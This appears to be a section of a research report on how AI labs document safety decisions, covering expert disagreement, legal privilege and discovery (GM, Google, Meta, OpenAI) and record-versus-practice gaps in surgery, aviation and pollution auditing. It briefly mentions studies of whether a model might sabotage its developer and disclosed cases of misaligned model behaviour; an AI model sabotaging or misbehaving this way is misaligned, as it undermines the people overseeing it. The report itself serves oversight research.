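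METR also examined Mythos 5.1 and suspected that it could not fully automate AI research. It found the model strong on tasks where success is easy to measure, but below expert level in what it called researcher "judgement" or "taste". In November, METR (2026) took a similar view of Mythos 5.2, calling full automation unlikely but uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) did not accept Anthropic's position on Mythos 5.2. His review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

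### How well experts agree

Researchers rely on their own taste when they say that models lack it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how far safety researchers share one another's taste. They used Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals and recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

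Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Fewer than one in five comparisons met that condition.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with that person's choice 77% of the time, and thought this was probably slightly too low. The estimate covers only clear cases, and even there it implies disagreement almost a quarter of the time.

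Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In 17% of cases one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More often, they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality (21%). A conversation can quickly correct a misreading, but it may not change what someone expects of future AI.

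Experts in other fields do not agree perfectly either. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas across 12 fields, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound.

*TASTE* measures agreement between experts, so it cannot show whether they were right. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, and ten people who agree may share a blind spot. The judges had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Someone who has worked with a model every day for weeks has much more evidence, so the study may understate how reliable Anthropic's staff are. The study is still a reason to be wary of a ruling that depends on one person's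 impression, especially in a close case.

### Whether to insist on written reasons

Some people argue, with some evidence, that making experts justify themselves in writing produces worse decisions. In 1991, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who had to analyse their reasons beforehand were further from those of trained tasters than the ratings of students who just tasted the jams. Experts may do better, since they have more practice at describing what they notice.

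Something similar could happen at a lab. If OpenAI had required its testers to name a specific fault in GPT-4o, a tester with only a vague sense that something was wrong might have reported nothing. A written process can also favour quantitative evidence, which is roughly the mistake OpenAI made.

Nobody can check an unrecorded judgment against what happens next, and colleagues can't learn from it after the expert leaves. Some knowledge seems tacit only because nobody has asked about it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic prepared its first report on whether a model might sabotage the company or others. Staff had to talk to hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange and whom they would tell. In the process, they found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered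 for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying.

The work took about six months, and Anthropic published the report well after releasing the model. Writing everything down in that much detail would be too slow for most release decisions.

People can record a judgment without recording the reasons for it. A tester could write only "feels off, fairly sure" before seeing the A/B results. After enough releases, the lab would know whether that tester's feelings predict trouble. This takes very little effort and doesn't force anyone to invent an explanation. The *TASTE* results suggest that confidence is worth recording too, at least once people have talked through their disagreements.

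Tracking how often experts are right works for judgments they make often and can soon check, such as whether an update will annoy or flatter users. It works much less well for a ruling that a model cannot automate AI research, because labs make few such rulings and may not learn for a long time whether they were right. In those cases, another expert needs the reasons for the ruling, however incomplete, to have something to examine before the release. That expert also needs enough time with the model to form a separate opinion. METR formed one on Opus 4.6 only after the public had been using the model for months.

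## How do lawyers and the fear of lawsuits change what gets written?

An expert who could explain a worry may still decide not to put it in writing. A company sued in the United States usually has to hand over relevant documents, in a process called discovery, so a sentence that an engineer typed in a hurry may reach a jury years later. Company lawyers therefore advise employees to write carefully, and employees are sometimes more cautious than the lawyers intended.

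### What a company can withhold and what it must keep

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with lawyers, as well as material prepared for litigation. American law treats these as two separate protections.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court held that this includes employees' communications with their company's lawyers for that purpose, although the privilege belongs to the company. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. An engineer who tells a company lawyer that a test failed can keep quiet about the conversation, but must still answer if asked under oath whether the test failed.

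Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as notes of witness interviews. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege because a court can order the company to hand over facts that its opponents badly need and can't get elsewhere. Courts are much more reluctant to make lawyers reveal their own opinions of a case.

A company normally gives up privilege, or "waives" it, by showing the communication to outsiders or relying on it in its defence. The crime-fraud exception also removes the protection if the client used the lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. In a copyright case about Meta's AI training, Hixson (2025), a federal magistrate judge, refused to apply the exception to a document because Meta had created it after the alleged crime was over.

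The duty to preserve evidence has the opposite effect. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records. This duty can be very broad. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even those users had asked it to delete. That order's requirement ended in autumn 2025. The duty to preserve evidence also applies to safety incidents, and several states asked OpenAI to preserve documents after the Hugging Face break-in.

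The duty to preserve records for a lawsuit covers only records that exist. A court can penalize a company for deleting the minutes of a safety meeting after someone sues, but usually not for never having taken minutes. Someone who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to write less.

These are American rules, and others differ. In EU competition investigations, for example, communications with a company's own in-house lawyers are not privileged.

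### The General Motors ignition switch

The best-documented example of how lawyers and the fear of lawsuits affect safety records comes from the car industry. In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began to recall cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while driving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM linked the switches to more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). For 11 years, GM's engineers, safety investigators and lawyers had treated the switch as a "customer satisfaction" problem because they wrongly believed that drivers could still steer a stalled car.

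GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. He told a Senate subcommittee that his job was to find the facts and report them to GM's board (Senate Commerce Committee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014).

A 2008 presentation taught GM employees how to write about safety. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports recommended substitutions such as "issue, condition, matter" for "problem", "does not perform to design" for "defect", and "potential safety implications" for "safety". Slides from 2008 that the US road safety regulator made public listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "Challenger".

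Some of this advice is sound. "Defect" has a legal meaning that an engineer may not intend, and a description of what the car did is more useful than an alarming adjective. But "does not perform to design" could describe a rattling glovebox, so a manager skimming a report might not realise that somebody could die. The presentation can't have started the problem, though, because by 2008 GM had already been misclassifying the switch for years.

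Valukas also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought GM's lawyers disapproved. He could find no clear record of many meetings, but he did not establish that lawyers had banned note-taking. Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* says he called the supposed rule an "urban myth". Training on which words to avoid may have been enough to make employees think notes were banned.

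The evidence for the "GM nod" is weaker. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, used the phrase for meetings where everybody agreed to a plan and then did nothing. Others at GM knew the phrase, but Aerossurance points out that the report gave no evidence of how common the behaviour was. Valukas had stronger evidence that responsibility was unclear. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes him as saying that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that it was "impenetrable" to work out who had decided anything.

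When people nod at a plan but never carry it out, the problem is especially hard for a later reviewer to detect. If somebody had taken minutes, the minutes would have recorded an agreement, and the reviewer could have found the problem only by noticing that no work followed.

GM's lawyers had some of the best evidence that the cars were dangerous, because injured people were suing. According to Insurance Journal (2014), the report described lawyers who failed to heed warnings that the company could face punitive damages. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, listed the report's other charges, including that the lawyers missed the pattern in the lawsuits and did not take safety issues to more senior lawyers. The magazine also questioned whether the charges were fair. A lawyer trying to settle one claim at a time may not see each claim as a report of a dangerous car.

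Valukas's report has limits. His firm, Jenner & Block, was already GM's outside counsel. In November 2014, Insurance Journal reported on emails that the report did not include. They showed GM ordering hundreds of thousands of replacement parts almost two months before the recall, although the law requires carmakers to report a safety defect within five days. Valukas had found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" and no deliberate concealment, but lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, said documents from their case showed a cover-up, the ABA Journal reported. In a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator about the defect.

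The Melton case also shows that lawsuits can expose what companies hide, as well as make them more secretive. An engineer working for the family found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, which had helped hide the defect from investigators. The threat of legal discovery may have discouraged GM's employees from writing things down, but the process exposed much of what they had done.

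*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) is marked "Privileged and Confidential" on its cover, but GM released it. When people suing the company asked for the notes of Valukas's interviews, a federal judge ruled in January 2015 that GM could withhold them. The public got the conclusions and a long account of the evidence, but could not check that account against what witnesses had told the investigators.

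### Copying in a lawyer and turning off the chat history

Google turned some of the same caution into company policy. For years it gave employees training called Communicate with Care. The US Department of Justice, which sued Google in 2020 over its dominance of internet search, said the training taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails, mark them as privileged and ask for advice, whether or not they needed any. Often the lawyer never replied. Google answered that it taught staff about privilege as other American companies did, and that it had already given the department more than four million documents.

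Copying a lawyer on an email does not by itself make it privileged, because courts look at the email's purpose. But a company withholds the emails it considers privileged, and even if it is wrong, its opponents see them only if they challenge the claim and win. In 2022 Amit Mehta, the judge in the Google search antitrust case, declined to punish the company for copying lawyers on emails but made it recheck those the lawyers had not answered.

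Many of Google's internal chats also disappeared after 24 hours by default. When Google was legally required to preserve evidence, it let employees decide whether to turn on history for each chat, and many left it off. A deleted chat is worse for a reviewer than an email wrongly labeled as privileged, because the email still exists and a judge can order its release.

Three federal judges criticised this conduct, but only one penalised Google for it. James Donato, who heard Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's app store, let jurors assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and remarked on "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no penalty for the lost chats because he had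 found Google liable without one. Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google in an advertising case in April 2025, wrote that its conduct "may well be sanctionable" but saw no need to decide whether to sanction it.

These were all competition cases. They are relevant because Google owns Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI labs, but there is no public evidence that Communicate with Care or the chat settings affected a decision about a model's safety.

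People who don't want a record can also talk instead of writing. Malay Mail (2025) quotes a filing from OpenAI's lawyers about their request for documents on Musk's 2025 bid to buy the company's assets. According to the filing, Musk's side explained the absence of documents by saying the bidders' communications were "primarily oral". OpenAI replied that this made it even more important to question the people involved. A business bid is not a safety decision, but an outsider asking about an unrecorded safety decision would also depend on what the participants remembered.

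Fear of lawsuits is only one reason people avoid leaving records. The clearest example of disappearing messages in an AI safety dispute is Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman, which Sutskever said he sent that way because he feared leaks.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The dispute at Meta was about whether lawyers changed the research, while those at Google and GM were mainly about how employees communicated. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers' mental health, and in 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered the company to produce internal documents that it considered privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers "explicitly advised" researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research, and that the lawyers gave this advice to limit the company's liability.

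Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which required only probable cause, far less than proof that Meta committed fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Even if Meta's answer is true, much of the problem may remain. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to drop a survey question, there is no finding to delete. If the researcher takes a conclusion out of a draft, most people in the company may never see it, because they read only the final version.

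Williams refused to reconsider, according to Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents people suing social media companies. Business groups then supported Meta at the District's highest court. In the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the court to reverse what the Chamber regarded as an expansion of the exception. The brief cites a 2023 guide for corporate lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, so advice about what to write is evidently common.

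On 16 July 2026 the court refused to step in, holding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). That test is hard to meet, so Williams's order stands without the higher court having said it was correct. In January a federal judge in California had gone the other way, deciding that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). Other companies therefore have no settled answer on when advice about research loses its protection.

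A company can avoid a damaging finding by not looking for it. A company that knows about a danger and does nothing is more exposed to punitive damages than one that doesn't know, although American courts can also hold companies liable for dangers they should have discovered. School districts suing Meta allege that it dropped a research project after early results suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious when they stopped using Facebook for a week. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that lawyers prompted the decision.

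These cases concern social media, but the incentive would be similar at an AI lab. A safety framework limits that incentive by committing the company in advance to test for certain dangers. The incentive remains for dangers the framework leaves out, and the company can usually decide how thoroughly to test for the rest. No public ruling or filing has shown an AI lab cancelling a safety test on legal advice, but this is weak reassurance because a study that was never commissioned leaves few records.

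### OpenAI's deleted books

A copyright dispute shows most clearly how privilege can hide the reasons for an AI company's decision. OpenAI had trained early models on two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which included books from Library Genesis, a pirate website. It deleted both datasets in 2022. Authors who later sued OpenAI wanted to know why, since the reason might show whether the company knew it was breaking the law.

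OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it was not using them. When the authors suing it asked for evidence of this, OpenAI said the subject was privileged, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had waived the privilege by disclosing one reason for the deletion and by claiming in its defense that any infringement was innocent. The *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025) includes a heading that accuses OpenAI of having "Deleted the Evidence".

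OpenAI denied any "flip-flopping". It said it had given the authors the unprivileged material, had never cited its lawyers' advice in its defense, and so had not used privilege as both "sword and shield".

In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege, but found no basis for the crime-fraud exception. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called the second finding "cold comfort" for OpenAI. OpenAI objected to the waiver ruling. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that the district judge, Sidney Stein, said at a January hearing that "it's not a good look" for the company to have changed its position. But Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reversed Wang's order on 6 February,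 so OpenAI can keep the communications private.

This decision was not about safety, and no one outside the company knows what the messages say, but the same thing could easily happen with a safety decision. Because privilege does not cover facts, it is much less of an obstacle to learning whether a test failed than to learning why someone made a decision. If people worked out their reasons with a lawyer, there may be no other account of those reasons to request.

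Labs can legitimately use legal privilege to keep accounts of staff decisions private. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that an internal investigation may be privileged even if regulations also require it, as long as obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes. A company needs legal advice after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, so its lawyers could properly run the review of what staff did. Outsiders might then see the technical findings but not the account of who decided what. There is no evidence about whether this is why OpenAI's technical report included so little about the staff's reasoning.

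In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, in the copyright case (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). The journal had come to light in Musk's lawsuit. Executives who have watched a colleague's journal become evidence in two lawsuits may well choose not to keep one, and outsiders would then lose about the most candid record of a decision they could hope for.

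In the same ruling, Wang found that a witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was "not sufficiently or properly prepared", and that the lawyers' objections and the answers that followed had frustrated the questioning. Even a court that can compel testimony can have trouble getting a witness to provide information that the company did not write down or does not have to show.

### The WilmerHale review

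The review of Altman's dismissal in November 2023 is the closest of these cases to an AI safety decision. After he returned, OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024, and the board expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's review on its website. In April 2026, Tech Brew reported, in an article about an investigation by The New Yorker, that the review had never produced a written report. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), citing Reuters, had said that OpenAI "has not made the report public", which implies that one existed. The New Yorker's claim is more specific, and PYMNTS may have used "report" loosely for the firm's findings. *OpenAI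 Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about the firing. No report has become public since, but that is weak evidence that none was written, because OpenAI could have claimed privilege over one.

If there was no written report, WilmerHale presumably gave its findings to the board orally, perhaps with slides or notes. Lawyers have legitimate reasons to report this way. A written report can leak, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published. Reporting orally also leaves no written report for an opponent to demand in a lawsuit.

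The clearest example of what readers lost is the summary's statement that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified that three incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board had contributed to the decision. Both accounts could be right if the directors cared about the incidents because they thought Altman had been dishonest, without thinking any model was dangerous. A report like the one Valukas wrote would have shown how WilmerHale dealt with the incidents, or whether it knew about all of them.

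Musk's lawyers made a similar complaint before the trial. They wanted to keep the findings from jurors, arguing that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary and that they had little chance to examine the investigation's scope or independence.

An oral report also makes it harder for the organisation itself to learn from a review. Zico Kolter, who now chairs OpenAI's safety committee, joined its board five months after the review ended. Unless good notes survive, he and other later directors would have to rely on colleagues' memories of the most serious inquiry yet into how the company's leaders treated its safety process.

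### The case for privilege

The Supreme Court said in Upjohn that privilege exists "to encourage full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients". People who have made a mistake often need advice most urgently. If what they told a lawyer could be used against the company, they would have reason to say less, and the lawyer would give worse advice.

AI labs, like anyone else, have to be honest with their lawyers to get useful help. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's staff had to decide whom to tell, what to preserve and whether anyone had broken the law. Lawyers can also make a company safer, as when Mira Murati checked Altman's claim about GPT-4 Turbo with OpenAI's top lawyer.

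It is hard to measure how much candour legal privilege produces, since nobody can compare privileged conversations with the ones that would have happened without it. The argument that privilege encourages candour is strongest for real requests for legal advice, and it doesn't support copying in a lawyer who has nothing to advise on. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a lawyer's advice to rewrite research. A lawyer who tells a researcher not to call something illegal is correcting an amateur legal opinion, but one who asks the researcher to leave out a result is changing what the company knows about its own product.

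Privilege also limits who can read a document. An honest analysis of why a test went wrong may be most useful to engineers on other teams and at other labs, or to an outside evaluator, but sharing it outside the lab could waive the privilege.

### Protecting reports that people do write

Aviation found a way to protect candid accounts and still circulate them. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

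The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, publishes the reports in a searchable database and sends warnings about hazards. It has received more than two million reports.

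The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. Because people choose what to report, the database can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

American hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a specialist patient safety organisation, and the law keeps that analysis out of most lawsuits. This protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other records the hospital keeps for separate reasons, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. The boundary has caused disputes, and in 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal law to withhold reports on medical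 errors that state law required them to make.

Both schemes send protected reports to people whose job is to look for patterns across many cases, which GM's lawyers failed to do with their lawsuits. Attorney-client privilege, by contrast, makes it safer to tell one lawyer, but the account may stay with that lawyer.

AI developers have nothing quite like this. OpenAI's process for disclosing misaligned behaviour is voluntary and gives employees no legal protection for what they write. California's SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports to the state from public-records requests, but that does not by itself stop an opponent in a lawsuit from demanding the company's own copy. An engineer at a lab who writes a frank account of a near miss therefore has less protection than a pilot who does the same.

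Copying the aviation scheme would not be simple. Pilots' reports are mostly about errors that hurt nobody, while an AI incident may harm another company or the public, and the victims would have a fair claim to know what happened. One compromise, based on the hospital law, would keep ordinary records such as test logs and shutdown orders open to courts and protect only the candid analysis that staff write afterwards. Removing names from reports also may not hide who filed them, because there are only a few leading labs.

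## How far can records differ from practice where both have been measured?

No public study compares an AI lab's safety records with direct observation of its work. Researchers have compared records with observed practice in operating theatres, hospital wards and factories, and observers have ridden in airline cockpits to see what pilots' reports leave out. The records usually made the work look better than it was, but the size of the gap varied widely.

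### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and says each check aloud.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations with video of the same operations. All took place in one operating room at Copenhagen University Hospital between August and October 2021. The local checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off in the patient's electronic record. When reviewing the video, the researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right stage. Teams completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the video.

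The gap was much wider for some items. According to the records, team members introduced themselves in 43 of the 45 operations, but the researchers saw this in only three. The team skipped the final pause in nine operations, but only three records left it out, so nurses must have recorded at least six pauses that did not happen.

Part of the gap comes from the strict definition. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine but rarely said so. Every team counted the instruments and sponges aloud, but many did it more than ten minutes before closing the wound, too early to meet the definition. Those patients were probably safer than the 47% suggests. The definition can't explain the missing introductions, though, because people can only introduce themselves aloud.

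At the first pause, the records fell into two groups. In 31 operations the nurse ticked almost everything, and 12 of the 15 items were ticked every time. In the other 14 the nurse left many boxes blank, mostly for the anaesthetists' checks. It seems likely that nurses often ticked the boxes in one go, because recording each check as it happened would probably have produced a more varied pattern. Some records also understated what was done. Every team confirmed the patient's identity, but six records omitted it.

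This was a small study of one room, and the staff had agreed to be filmed. Larger studies make a looser comparison. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, collected 854 observations from ten hospitals in a state where hospitals had reported that using the checklist was standard practice, and found that teams often did not fully comply with it. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, also found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

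*Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of cases but varied widely in how much of it they completed. In Copenhagen, too, the records and the video both showed that the first two pauses always took place, but they differed on what people did during them. A record may therefore be fairly good evidence that a review happened but poor evidence of how thorough it was. At a lab like OpenAI, for example, the minutes might accurately show that the Safety Advisory Group met but not how closely it examined the test results.

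Observers also make mistakes. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist* (Poon, Zuckerman and Mainthia, 2013), medical students and nurses observed the pause before surgery, and the two groups' results differed significantly on 10 of 11 items.

A large gap can shrink. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen, 2021) describes a hospital in Adelaide that raised its use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% over five rounds of changes.

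### Errors that nobody reports

A nurse has to fill in a checklist for every operation, but staff choose whether to file an incident report. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and Merchant, 2024) found 11,302 errors in an audit of prescriptions at two children's hospitals, and staff had filed incident reports on 36 of them.

Most of the potentially serious errors went unreported because nobody noticed them. Of 2,224 such errors, staff detected 580 and reported only 25, about 4% of those they detected. Observers for *Paediatric medication incident reporting* also watched staff giving medicines and recorded 2,883 errors, of which 144 were associated with harm to a patient. None had an incident report.

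Earlier research at two large Sydney hospitals found no relationship between the number of incidents staff reported and the number of errors researchers found, according to Macquarie University's *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. A hospital with few reports might be safe, or its staff might not be reporting errors. Similarly, the six cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 don't show that its models misbehave more than those of a lab that disclosed none.

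*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covers 28 studies that compared ways of finding medication problems. Direct observation found the most problems and incident reports the fewest, but incident reports are still useful because they generally produced fewer false alarms.

### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines had a similar problem with pilots' reports. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, points out that normalization of deviance keeps shortcuts out of these reports, because crews do not report what they regard as normal. Flight recorders can show that an aircraft exceeded a limit, but not what the crew were doing beforehand.

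In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat during an ordinary flight and writes down errors and how the crew handle them. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reported results from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. On 49% of the flights, observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure, such as running through a checklist from memory.

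Flights with no deliberate departures from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Breaking a rule may lead to other mistakes, or careless crews may do more of both. Difficult flights are a less likely explanation, since complications such as bad weather were about equally common in all three groups.

On 4% of the flights, the aircraft was too fast, too low or otherwise unstable shortly before landing. Crews abandoned the landing in only 3% of those cases. In 87% they continued and landed uneventfully, and in the remaining 10% they touched down too early, too late or well off the centreline. Pilots who land safely after a bad approach have little reason to report it, and may conclude that it is fine to continue next time.

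These figures do not give a ratio of actual to reported errors, because Werfelman did not say how many official reports came from the same flights. The airlines volunteered, and crews could refuse an observer. Those who accepted knew someone was watching, so the true rate of deliberate departures could be higher than 49%. On the other hand, observers had to infer from behaviour whether a departure was deliberate. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collected the data, told a conference, "It's not perfect, but it gets us close."

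Airlines take steps to help crews behave normally while being observed. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, report that observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers, and that management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) warns that pilots who think management is spying on them may give an "angel" performance. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident or incident, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation before then.

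### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Those studies show that records and practice differ, but they provide less evidence about why. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the causes, carried out in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

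Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and gave most of them only a formal review.

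Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system. In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.

In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's, then divided by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings to put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor agreed with the engineers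 on average.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. This suggests that auditors were making up figures that met the limit without looking suspiciously low.

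The gap for particulates was unusually large. Across all pollutants, the engineers found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors reported nearly 85%.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Some misreporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

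The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work at the same time, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Pollution may also have changed between an auditor's visit and the engineers' visit, which was typically about ten days later. But ordinary variation would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

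### What predicts a large gap

Records in these studies were least reliable where they were easy to complete and nobody checked them independently. They were probably even less reliable when the person reporting was under time pressure or stood to gain from a good result.

The best evidence for three of these four conditions comes from Gujarat, where auditors could invent a reading at no cost, rarely faced checks and depended on the plant for future work. Personal gain is not essential, however, since the Copenhagen nurses gained little from a false tick beyond completing the form.

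The evidence on time pressure is weaker. The US National Academies list it among the reasons hospital staff don't report errors, along with fear of punishment and seeing no benefit in reporting. In Copenhagen, surgical teams completed about three percentage points more of the checklist for each extra hour an operation lasted. This is consistent with time pressure reducing completion, but the effect is small.

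The medication studies suggest that a problem may also go unreported because the person who should report it does not recognise it. This is one possible reason the warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026 did not reach the leaders responsible.

Public evidence suggests that these conditions hold to different degrees at AI labs. The evidence is clearest for gain, since labs assess their own models and earn money by releasing them, and many OpenAI employees have owned shares in the company. Individual testers may have the opposite incentive, because their job is to find dangers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also published embarrassing findings about themselves.

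What people stand to gain can also affect which results they check. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers. A pollution auditor who repeated only the readings above the limit would make a plant look cleaner, even if each repeated reading was honest.

The effort needed to make a record varies a lot within a single lab. Nobody could have produced Anthropic's first sabotage report by filling in a checklist. But a company can write in one sentence that daily use convinced its staff a model was not dangerous, and readers cannot tell how much work went into that judgment.

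Independent checks exist, such as METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey, but they are uneven. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero even on internal audit. The results from Gujarat suggest that once the Illinois audits begin, it will matter who chooses and pays the auditors.

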